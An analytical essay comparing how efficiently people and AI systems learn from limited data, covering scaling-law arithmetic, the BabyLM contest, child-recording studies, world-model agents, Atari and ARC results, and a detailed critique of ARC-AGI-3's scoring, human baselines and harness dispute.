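The LessWrong essay gives examples that favour the machine. A leading model can often use unfamiliar programming tools after reading their documentation once, and it can follow a company's coding conventions within a session. But this in-context learning does not last, whereas a programmer who reads the same documentation remembers some of it and improves with use. The new material also resembles much of what the model already knows.

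Patel and the essay are therefore partly describing different tasks. To find out how much of the inefficiency Patel describes comes from missing knowledge, researchers would have to give an educated person and a pretrained model the same short course in a subject new to both, then plot each one's performance after every lesson and again a month later.

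## Can known methods learn from human-sized amounts of data?

Byrnes expects current methods to fall short of people even when the machine has had plenty of earlier experience, because he thinks the brain runs a much better learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. He guesses that a program using that algorithm could reach human level, at human speed, on roughly one consumer gaming graphics card, which would also be enough for all of its training. The LessWrong essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues instead that researchers already know most of the missing parts, and that combining them in larger models, with more computation for each example, would close most of the gap.

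Byrnes supports his view with a thought experiment about driving. Suppose a general-purpose learning program spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching YouTube and reading books, then gets 30 hours of practice in real cars. If any known algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person this way, Byrnes says, somebody would have done it already, because it would be far easier than what self-driving companies do now. Since the program also gets years of experience before it drives, one can't answer him by pointing out that teenagers do.

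The essay's author concedes in reply that a few ideas are missing, especially a way to train a world model (a learned predictor of what an environment will do next) that generalizes to new situations. But the author gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, an existing game-playing program, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, though nobody has tested this. Two years of continuous driving is almost 600 times the teenager's 30 hours, but much less than the teenager's whole life so far.

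The two positions overlap. Byrnes thinks the undiscovered algorithm is a form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a world model and plans with it. The essay also treats this as the main thing language models lack. The dispute is over whether existing model-based methods mostly need engineering and scale or are still missing something fundamental.

The essay doubts that the brain's advantage comes from its learning rule, the way it changes its connections after an error. Neural networks use backpropagation, which works backwards through the network to find how much each parameter contributed to the error. The brain almost certainly does something else, but the known biological alternatives suit the limits of living cells and tend to do worse on computers. Researchers have also spent more than a decade proposing replacements for Adam, the standard method of adjusting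 parameters, and many leading developers still use it. This is decent evidence against a simple replacement that would make today's networks thousands of times more efficient, but weaker evidence against Byrnes, who expects a different design altogether.

### What model size alone can do

The brain has about 150 trillion connections, while Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's largest models, is rumoured to have about 10 trillion parameters. If a connection is equivalent to one parameter, which is very uncertain, the brain is 15 times as large. Larger models need less data to reach a given level of accuracy, so the essay cites size as part of the explanation.

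A formula from 2022 makes it possible to estimate how large a part. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted what researchers now call the Chinchilla law to the results:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>*a*</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>*b*</sup>

*L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even the best possible model would have, since no model can predict text perfectly. The middle term is the extra loss from having too small a model, and the last term is the extra loss from having too little data.

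The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. With a fixed budget, a developer should therefore enlarge the model until a further small increase in size would help no more than the matching cut in data would hurt. This happens when:

*a* × *A*/*N*<sup>*a*</sup> = *b* × *B*/*D*<sup>*b*</sup>

The size term is then *b*/*a* times the data term, so the two together equal (1 + *b*/*a*) × *B*/*D*<sup>*b*</sup>.

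Now let the model grow without limit. The size term disappears, and the data term can rise to fill its place without any change in the loss. If *D*′ is the smaller amount of data that is now enough:

*B*/*D*′<sup>*b*</sup> = (1 + *b*/*a*) × *B*/*D*<sup>*b*</sup>

*D*/*D*′ = (1 + *b*/*a*)<sup>1/*b*</sup>

With the original values, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28, this comes to about 8.5. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues found problems with the original fit and corrected the values to about *a* = 0.348 and *b* = 0.366, which gives about 7.1. An infinitely large model would therefore still need more than a tenth of the data. Making the model 15 times larger, to match the brain, would cut the data needed by a factor of only about four.

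Patel uses this result to argue that people must be on a different learning curve, which follows if the law holds for human-sized amounts of data. A person takes in about 200 million words by age 18, or about 300 million tokens. By the original fit, an infinitely large model trained on that much text would only match an ordinary model whose size is matched to its data and which was trained on 2.6 billion tokens, compared with 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout.

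The calculation assumes that the starting model has the best ratio of size to training data for its computing budget, and many models don't. Developers often train a small model on far more text than is optimal under the scaling law, because small models are cheaper to run. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. An infinitely large model could match it with about a fifty-fifth of the data according to the original fit, or less than a hundredth according to the corrected fit. That saving is much larger than Patel's tenfold, but still small compared with a gap of about 100,000-fold.

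The extrapolation also goes far beyond the evidence. Hoffmann and colleagues' models had at most about 16 billion parameters, and each trained on at least 5 billion tokens, more than anyone hears or reads in a lifetime. The law describes training in which a model sees each text once. According to the LessWrong essay, repeating the same text up to four times works nearly as well as training on the same amount of new text. Multiplying this saving by the other saving would give a total of about thirtyfold, but it is doubtful that they combine this way.

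More importantly, the exponents apply to one way of training, in which a standard network predicts the next token of ordinary text. A method that learned more from each example could have a different *b*. So although the law rules out size as the whole explanation, and weakens the parts of the essay that rely on brain size, it leaves open what better training could do.

### Language models with a child's supply of words

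The annual BabyLM contest tests this directly by asking researchers to train language models on about as many words as a child hears. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which presents the first round's results, reports that large models use far more text and still do worse than people on many of the tests.

*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest full results. Entrants could use 100 million words in the main track and 10 million in a smaller one. For the first time, the organisers limited repetition to the equivalent of ten passes through the data. They had noticed in 2024 that more passes gave better scores, and they considered dozens or hundreds of exposures to the same text unrealistic for a child.

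Changes to the network or the training objective worked best. The winners included a diffusion model, which learns to restore damaged text instead of writing it from left to right. Curriculum learning, which usually means starting with easy material, was the most popular approach but not among the most effective. This is some evidence against the idea that children learn efficiently because adults speak simply to them at first.

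Models that fill in hidden words have done well in several rounds. Wilcox et al. (2025) review the first round and recommend its winner, LTG-BERT, as a starting point for training on little text. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, was trained both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next word. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the best model on language tasks in the 10-million-word track of 2025 changed which words it hid as training went on. Next-word prediction alone, the usual objective for large models, is probably not the best way to learn from a small amount of text.

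However, the contest's models had a serious weakness in in-context learning. The organisers wanted to test them by putting tasks in the input, as people do with commercial chatbots, instead of fine-tuning each model for each task. Charpentier and colleagues concluded that there was too little training data for this to work reliably. They cite earlier research in which the internal mechanisms needed for in-context learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Large models use in-context learning to pick up new notations and tools quickly, so their best performance on small amounts of new material depends on earlier training on far more text than a person gets.

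Training with images or conversation, which children also have, did not solve the problem. Models trained on both text and images scored lower than those trained on text alone, though the design of that track may partly explain this. In another track, a larger model could correct the learner's sentences or give it feedback. Some entries in that track beat the baseline, but scores were generally lower than in the main text-only track.

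Critics question whether BabyLM's text resembles what a child hears. Only 29 million of its 100 million words come from transcripts of conversations with children, and the rest includes film subtitles and a simplified version of Wikipedia. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) points out that even the transcripts contain a lot of the children's own speech. Including that speech may not matter much. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026) trained models on thousands of hours of video of children's daily lives, and removing the child's speech lowered performance as much as removing random utterances.

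The 2026 round keeps the same word limits and adds Dutch and Chinese, as Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announce in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*. Versions in several languages should help show whether a method is only good at English.

### Learning from one child's recordings

Vong, Orhan and Lake (2024) trained a neural network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at various times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network had no built-in knowledge of language, but it learned to connect many everyday words with the right objects and could recognise some new examples of those objects.

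A team at Princeton University has since collected much denser recordings. *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (2026) describes about 1.18 million hours of audio and video from 15 American homes, where cameras and microphones ran 12 to 14 hours a day. In *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) used recordings from eight of the homes to train a separate learning program for each child. *Science* published the study in November, as Anastasia Kuznetsova-Fantoni (2026) reported for the Russian science site N + 1, but the details here come from the March preprint.

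Each program started from random numbers and went through its child's days in order. An encoder sorted the sound into 20-millisecond units, and a decoder learned to predict which unit would come next. The researchers counted a word as learned when the decoder could reliably predict its sequence of units in at least 15 different places.

At the end of each simulated day, the program replayed earlier speech, favoring recent days. This replay was essential. The program for one child, whom the researchers call Coral, received about 10 million words a year, but it learned few words if it went over the material five times or fewer. It needed 25 to 30 exposures a day, and more repetition than that helped little.

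With enough replay, Coral's program learned to distinguish 38 of the 39 English speech sounds and learned thousands of words by the equivalent of two years. Coral's parents reported that she understood 97 words from a standard checklist at 12 months, and a curve fitted to the program's progress gave 91. Across all eight children, the fitted curves for child and program reached the same points an average of 22 days apart.

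This is an impressive demonstration that a network can learn words from roughly human amounts of raw speech. But the close match in timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Raviv and colleagues adjusted three settings separately for each child, using that child's own progress. They set one of these, which controls when the decoder starts learning quickly, according to the age at which the child understood half of the checklist. It is therefore unsurprising that the program reached the halfway point at about the same age. The steepness of the curves, which they did not set in this way, matched only partly.

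A toddler who understands "cup" knows what the word refers to, whereas the program can only predict the rest of the word's sound from its beginning. The program was trained without pictures and learned no grammar. Its training speech was also cleaner than any child hears, because the researchers transcribed the recordings and had a speech generator read the transcripts in a few clear voices.

The tests with less data suggest that the program is less efficient than an ordinary child. With 30% of Coral's daily speech, or about 3 million words a year, it learned only 80 of the 649 words on the checklist by 24 months. With 10%, it learned none. Yet recordings in more homes suggest that young children typically hear a few million words a year from adults, and most of them learn to talk without difficulty. The figures are hard to compare exactly because they come from different microphones and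 counting methods.

The program may also replay more speech than a sleeping child could. Once it was "awake" for eight hours of speech a day, 25 exposures meant replaying those eight hours 24 times, which is 192 hours of replay. A toddler who sleeps for 12 hours would have to replay the speech at 16 times its normal speed. Brains do reactivate recent experience during sleep, but the study does not show that a child's brain does so this much.

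*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) also reports a limit to how closely models resemble children. If children get more from each additional word as they learn, and models don't, a model could match a child's vocabulary at one age without learning in the same way.

### Getting more from the same text

Replay saves data by using more computation, and several newer methods for large models do the same. One is synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to the LessWrong essay, the method finds pairs of related documents in the training text, trains a model to write one document of each pair from the other, and then uses that model to write new documents for pretraining. For example, a model trained on both a news report and a textbook chapter about earthquakes might learn to turn other news reports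 into textbook chapters.

Yang and colleagues tested this on models with 3 billion and 6 billion parameters, comparing it with repeating the original text and with an ideal case in which the model had 20 times as much original text. The new method achieved up to about 60% of the ideal case's improvement at answering questions. If scores rise by the same amount each time the data doubles, that is worth about six times as much text. This would help a company that is running out of text, but it closes only a small part of the gap with people.

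Before ordinary training, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained their model on data that contain no language. The data were grids of cells that change according to hidden rules, with a new random rule for each sequence. To predict the next state, the model had to infer the rule from the preceding states. After 160 million tokens of this, it reached a given level at ordinary prediction about 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. It even outperformed a model whose preliminary training used 1.6 billion tokens of web text.

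The benefit mostly disappeared when the researchers reset the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate each token to earlier ones. The model therefore seems to have learned a general way of finding patterns in its input. BabyLM's models have too little text to develop in-context learning. This kind of practice might help them develop it, although Lee and colleagues did not test it with as few words as a child encounters.

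*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* instead uses networks that pass the text through the same layers repeatedly, which gives the model more computation per word without adding parameters. BabyLM suits this approach because it limits the number of words but not how much computation a model can use on each one.

### Practising inside a world model

When a learner has to act, imagined practice in a world model can replace much of the real practice.

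Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap presented in 2025, did this for the building game Minecraft. It trained on 2,500 hours of video of people playing, along with their keyboard and mouse actions. It never played the real game during training, yet it learned to find diamonds, which requires a long series of steps such as gathering wood, making tools and digging. According to the LessWrong essay, it was the first system to do so from recordings alone, and it clearly outperformed earlier systems that had 100 times as much data.

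Dreamer 4 also needed few records of the players' actions. With the actions for only 100 of the 2,500 hours, its world model learned most of what it could learn with all of them. This is promising because video without recorded actions is plentiful. But 2,500 hours is more than a year of full-time work, and the recorded players already knew the game. A new human player can look for diamonds after much less practice, though that player already knows far more about the world than Dreamer 4 does.

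Byrnes argues that comparisons between machines and people should count imagined practice. AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, played 40 million games against itself, and he says this number would still matter for understanding how it learns even if all but 100 of the games had been imagined. A person playing chess in their head is hardly aware of anything else, so imagined practice takes the place of other experience.

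A commenter on the essay asked whether people might run such simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time, which Byrnes found implausible. Another suggestion in the comments was that people save effort by imagining in large steps. Someone planning a trip thinks of catching a train without simulating each movement of their legs, whereas most world models predict one small action at a time. If this explains part of the human advantage, better world models might need much less imagined practice than today's.

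Language models mostly don't learn from this kind of practice. Their reinforcement learning uses attempts at real tasks, and according to the essay, nobody has shown a world model broad enough to train a language model for everything it does. One commenter pointed out that a world model would often be pointless for programming, since running the code takes fewer resources and is more accurate than imagining the result. The potential savings are therefore greatest in slow or expensive activities such as running a business, where accurate world models are also hardest to build.

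### Atari games from a blank start

Atari games allow a fairer test of learning from little experience, because a program can start with no prior training and play for only as long as a person does. The standard version of the test allows 100,000 actions per game, each held for four frames. This amounts to just under two hours of play, about as long as the human tester had practised.

EfficientZero V2 (Wang and colleagues, 2024) learns a world model and searches through possible actions before choosing one. It also uses its improved model to learn more from old games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the human tester scores 1, it had a median of 1.29 and a mean of 2.43 over 26 games, and it beat the tester on 15 of them. The LessWrong essay gives scores for some of its best and worst games.

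| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human tester |
|---|---|---|
| *Crazy Climber* | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| *Asterix* | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| *Demon Attack* | 23,000 | 2,000 |
| *Alien* | 1,500 | 7,100 |
| *Seaquest* | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| *Private Eye* | 100 | About 70,000 |

This is the best evidence for the essay's view. With the same amount of playing time, a program with no other experience did better on most of the games than an adult who already knew about gravity, enemies and keys. So whatever the brain does differently isn't necessary for learning simple games quickly.

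The programs succeed mostly at games that require quick reactions and give frequent rewards. In *Private Eye*, a player has to search a large area for clues and scores few points while doing so, so the program gets little feedback about which actions are useful. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the tester beat every program on 9 of the 26 games. These games generally require exploring mazes, waiting for the right moment or connecting a reward to a much earlier action. The experiments with disguised games suggest that people's knowledge of what objects are for would help with much of this, so the programs' failures alone don't show that the brain has a better algorithm.

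The result still falls well short of what Byrnes asks for. EfficientZero V2 learns each game separately, so nothing it learns in *Asterix* makes it quicker at *Seaquest*. Researchers have also developed programs on this set of games for years, so some of the programs' success may come from settings that happen to suit these games. A person can learn to play a new game or cook a meal without such preparation.

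### Small models and ARC puzzles

Small networks trained from scratch have also done surprisingly well on the ARC grid puzzles. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025) presents the Tiny Recursive Model, which uses one small network repeatedly to improve its answer. With 7 million parameters, it solved 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 8% in ARC-AGI-2, better than most large language models at the time. CompressARC, by Liao and Gu, has 76,000 parameters and no pretraining. It trains on each puzzle separately, looking for the shortest description of it, and solves about 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles.

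These models can solve abstract puzzles without reading trillions of words, but their designers supplied useful knowledge in other ways. The Tiny Recursive Model trains on many altered copies of each puzzle, with the grid rotated or the colours exchanged. From these, it learns that such changes usually leave the rule intact, which people also tend to assume. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) reached about 60% on ARC-AGI-1 with networks designed for images. A commenter on the LessWrong essay cites this result as a sign that human assumptions about what things look like help solve even these supposedly abstract puzzles.

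The small models therefore support the essay's claim that the right built-in assumptions can greatly reduce the need for data. They provide less support for its claim that existing parts will combine into a general learner, because the assumptions that let them learn coloured-grid puzzles efficiently are of no use for learning chemistry or negotiating a contract. The drop from 45% to 8% between the two sets of puzzles suggests their skill is narrow even within ARC.

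### How much computation would it take?

If efficient learning mostly comes from replay, planning and larger models, it will take a lot of computation. By the essay's estimate, training a general AI will take at least a thousand times as much computation as the best gaming card can provide. Byrnes' much lower estimate rests mainly on his view of what the brain computes, and only partly on how little data people need.

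If the brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, as Cotra estimates, a gaming card that manages about 10<sup>14</sup> would run ten times slower than a person and need more than 300 years to get through 32 years of experience. The brain's 150 trillion connections, at one byte each, would also take up 150 terabytes, thousands of times what such a card can hold. For Byrnes's estimate to be right, most of the brain's activity and connections must be unnecessary for intelligence, or a program must be able to do the same work with far less computation and memory.

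His argument is that much of what happens in a neuron may be irrelevant to thought, just as most of a transistor's physics is irrelevant to a computer. Engineers need 22 parameters to describe that physics, but the computer depends only on whether the transistor is on or off. However, in 2021 researchers needed an artificial network with five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron, so a single connection in the brain might do more than a single parameter. It is unclear how much of that complexity the brain uses.

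So far, programs have learned only narrow skills from human-sized amounts of data on modest hardware. Raviv and colleagues needed 42 hours on a single data-centre chip, more powerful than a gaming card, to train a program on 30 months of a child's speech. The program learned to predict the sounds of words.

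## Can AI learn unfamiliar games in as few moves as people?

ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's third test, measures how much experience a fully trained model needs to master a game it has never seen. The foundation counts every move and has also had hundreds of people play the games. This makes ARC-AGI-3 the most direct test so far of the view that general intelligence means learning as efficiently as a person.

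In the foundation's first two tests, the coloured-grid puzzles, the test-taker gets all the examples at the start and only has to work out the rule. In ARC-AGI-3, a player also has to gather the evidence by trying actions and watching what happens.

### The games

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. The model is told in its prompt only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. People get the same information, so both have to work out what the keys do, what the rules are and how to win. Nothing on the grid changes until the player moves, so quick reactions don't help.

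Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned. One of the public games is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols. The designers left out letters, numbers and pictures of real things such as keys, so players have to rely on basic ideas about objects, space, movement and purpose. The games therefore resemble the disguised versions in Dubey and colleagues' experiments, which showed a key as a coloured block.

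*ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's technical report, explains that the designers also had a program press buttons at random. Apart from some introductory levels, they wanted random play to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

The foundation has published 25 of the 135 games. These 25 have 183 levels in total, according to *Schema* (2026), a paper on an agent that writes programs to model unfamiliar environments. The foundation keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and another 55 for its annual competition.

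### How the score works

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives this formula for each level that a model solves:

level score = (human baseline moves ÷ AI moves)²

A model that needs twice as many moves as the human baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. An unsolved level scores zero. The maximum for a level is 115%, which takes about 7% fewer moves than the baseline. (Read literally, the equation in the technical report would allow 132%, but the report's text and the documentation both give 115%.)

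A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so level 4 counts four times as much as level 1. The overall score is the average of the game scores.

Suppose a game has three levels, with human baselines of 10, 20 and 30 moves. A model solves the first in 10 moves and the second in 40, then fails the third.

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | AI moves | Level score |
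|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | Not solved | 0% |

(1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 0%) ÷ (1 + 2 + 3) = 25%

The model solved two of the three levels but scored only 25%, because it was slow on the second level and failed the third, which counts most. A model that solved all three levels with twice as many moves as the baseline would also score 25%. A system that learns everything slowly can therefore get the same overall score as one that learns the easy parts quickly and never learns the hard parts.

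Only moves that act on the game count. Reasoning and using software tools don't count, but restarting a level does, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026). To limit costs, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level. A model that solved the level at that point would score only 4% on it, so the cut-off has little effect on the score for that level, but it also keeps the model from reaching later levels.

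The foundation has changed the human baseline since launch. It was originally the second-best result among first-time players. Now it is the median result for each level among the people who completed that level. If an even number of people completed the level, the foundation uses the slower of the two middle results.

ARC Prize made the change because, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, an unlucky early choice in at least one level could make the lowest number of moves impossible to reach, however well someone played afterwards. At the same time, the foundation raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level would not spoil an otherwise excellent game.

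The foundation says the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point. But AI scores were close to zero at the time, and the effect could be much larger for a strong player. If the second-best person took 20 moves and the median person took 30, a model that took 30 would score 44% under the old rule and 100% under the new one.

With the higher maximum, a perfect score also no longer requires matching the baseline on every level, although the foundation still says it does. In a five-level game, a model that scored 115% on each of the first four levels could use almost 20% more moves than the baseline on the last and still score 100% overall.

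### What the human players did

The foundation tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. There were 486 participants according to the technical report, and 458 according to the later account of the study. Sessions lasted 90 minutes, and participants received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. They tried about nine games on average. They could play each game only once, though they could restart the level they were on. After 20 minutes on a game, the staff asked them to finish, and after 30 they had to stop.

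ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two people solved each game, usually out of about ten who tried it. The foundation required every game to meet this standard. Participants played 414 candidate games, and the foundation revised or dropped any that did not.

Individual players did far worse than 100%. In the foundation's published results for the 25 public games, people solved the game in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. All ten people who played the easiest game solved it, but only 2 of 14 solved one of the hardest. Many who failed had still learned a good deal. In that hard game, the ten best players all completed at least six of the nine levels.

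OpenAI has used the same records to estimate that the average human tester scored 48%. This seems plausible given how many people failed to finish. It is certainly more plausible than the claim in Alberto's July 2026 commentary, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, that humans "reliably score >90%".

The completion rate probably understates what people can do. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, so most people who failed gave up long before their time ran out. This was reasonable, since they had only $5 at stake and other games to play. The foundation excluded people who rushed through games with little effort, but it would still count a player who tried for six minutes and moved on.

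The baseline for each level also excludes people who failed it. This makes the test harder for AI, though critics can fairly object that the baseline does not represent the average person. If fewer than half of the players solve a level, the median player never solves it, so any model that does is ahead of that player. Excluding people who failed also makes the baseline less reliable on late levels. In the game that two people solved, the baseline for the final level depends on just those two.

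### From under 1% to 99.9%

At the launch in March 2026, the best model scored 0.37%, The Decoder reported. The year before, an older and simpler approach had won a preview competition with a score of 12.58% on three hidden games. It used a small neural network that learned which moves would change the screen and then explored as widely as it could. Those games were a different and much smaller set, but the result suggests that large language models were then worse at exploring an unfamiliar game than a program with almost no prior knowledge.

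The language models improved quickly. The table shows scores on the semi-private games. The July figures come from Alberto and from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the September ones from ARC Prize.

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 0.37% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with the new baseline | April 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
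| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | September 2026 | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that passes inputs to a model and controls what information the model keeps from one step to the next. Astra's two scores come from the same model playing the same games. Much of the debate over ARC-AGI-3 has been about which kind of harness gives a fair result.

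### The harness dispute

The foundation was at first strict about harnesses because a clever one can do part of the model's work. It had researchers build harnesses around existing models using three of the public games, then tested them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that such gains do not carry over to unfamiliar games. This example only partly supports that conclusion, because neither game is on the foundation's list of the three used to build the harnesses, so the harness apparently did carry over to one of them.

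For official scores, the foundation therefore used a minimal harness with no tools. OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that this harness made its models lose information from earlier moves. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only a record of past moves and brief notes, and it dropped the oldest part of that record once it passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold at most about the last 42 grids, while a single late level can take a person 50 moves.

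OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but OpenAI's figure is for the public games and Opus 5's official score is for the semi-private ones. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so the comparison probably favours OpenAI. However, ARC Prize's documents are inconsistent about which games are harder. Its technical report calls the private games significantly more difficult, while its current testing policy says the public ones are harder.

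Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's complaint. He would still bar harnesses that are made for the test or contain knowledge of its format, but he considers general settings fair if every customer can use them. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but he finds the differences acceptable as long as companies report their settings and the cost.

The foundation now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. The table gives Astra's results, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

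| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

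The foundation runs each test only once, so a difference of a point or two means little, but the gap between the harnesses is far too large to be chance. When Astra could keep its earlier thoughts, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. Without them, it had to work out much of the game again at every move, and more reasoning generally helped. It is unclear why Astra did better with no reasoning than with low reasoning.

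The Provider Adapter harness is the better choice for a comparison with people, because someone playing in San Francisco can remember their earlier thoughts without writing them down. A person who forgot everything between moves except a few notes would probably do badly too. The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, and it also tests whether a model records what it will need later. The foundation believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions, but no human player had to rely on notes in this way.

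### Fewer moves than people

With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. On average, it used 51.7% fewer. The foundation found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually needs about as many moves as a person or fewer. Before launch, the foundation had thought that an AI might need far more exploration than a person, even in games it solved.

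*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) found a similar pattern with an agent that writes and runs its own code. In one run, the agent solved 143 of the 183 public levels. On those levels, it used a median of 0.77 times as many moves as people did, but it scored only 59.4% overall, mostly because of the levels it failed.

The paper attributes the failures to perception, since the agent has to interpret a grid of numbers where a person sees a coloured picture. The foundation had ruled out perception as the main obstacle because the right harness let a model solve games it had failed completely. But a harness may succeed partly by making the grid easier to read, so perception could still be the main obstacle.

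These results show that at least one model can learn unfamiliar games of this kind in fewer moves than a typical successful person. How much we can conclude from this about learning depends on what the move count leaves out.

### Thinking is free

A player can think as long as it likes between moves without affecting its score. An agent that builds a model of the game can test thousands of plans inside it without adding to its move count, as *Memento 3* (2026) notes of its own system. In a separate test, the foundation let Astra run code, and Astra wrote a maze solver, a combat solver and a program to predict the patrols. The human players had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. Astra's official scores don't come from such tools, because the foundation doesn't turn them on by default.

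A measure of sample efficiency should leave out thinking, and the human players' thinking wasn't counted either. But the players had little reason to think for long, because their pay depended on solving games, not on using few moves. People in that position will press a few keys to see what happens, which makes the human baseline easier to beat.

A more serious problem is that the move count mixes learning with planning. Suppose the shortest solution to a level takes 20 moves. A person spends 20 moves learning the rules and 40 on a clumsy solution, for a total of 60. A model also spends 20 moves learning the rules but then plays the shortest solution, for a total of 40. The model gets the maximum score even though it learned the rules no faster than the person.

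*ARC Prize 2025* treats action efficiency and learning efficiency as the same thing, but this example shows why they can differ. Astra's average of 51.7% fewer moves doesn't measure how much of the saving came from better planning. The foundation publishes replays of its tests, so researchers could separate learning from planning by looking for when a player starts to act as if it knows the rules. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) similarly proposes studying how a system revises its beliefs when the evidence changes, alongside how efficiently it finishes.

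The thinking that Astra does without penalty is also expensive. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. The foundation paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried. If people solve 42% of games, as on the public set, that comes to roughly $35 per solved game including the bonus, so Astra cost about ten times as much. The foundation also compares Astra's cost with that of the electricity a brain uses, which would be less than a tenth of a cent per game. That comparison is unfair because OpenAI's prices also have to cover chips, staff and profit.

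### Does earlier training explain the result?

Astra was trained on an enormous amount of text before it played its first game, and the ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't account for this. The score therefore measures marginal efficiency, or how efficiently a player learns a new game given what it already knows. The human players also had decades of experience, probably including video games, so the comparison is reasonable in this respect. But Chollet's formula for intelligence adjusts for prior knowledge, so the same number of moves earns less credit if training had already supplied much of the answer.

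The test relies on unfamiliar games to prevent this. The foundation keeps the semi-private games secret and bars companies from keeping any data from them, though it concedes that some could leak over time. But as with the grid puzzles, a developer could train a model on thousands of similar games without having the actual ones.

The Decoder raises this possibility for Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Witness, a private test of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, provides some evidence for it. Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with two other models, and improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. It did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

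Ning says this fits training on data from the same genre, but his test can't show what data Anthropic used. If a model knows the rules before its first move, its low number of moves reflects earlier learning. Astra came out later still, and similar training could explain some of its success. To find out, researchers would need to test it on games whose format and rules are both unfamiliar.

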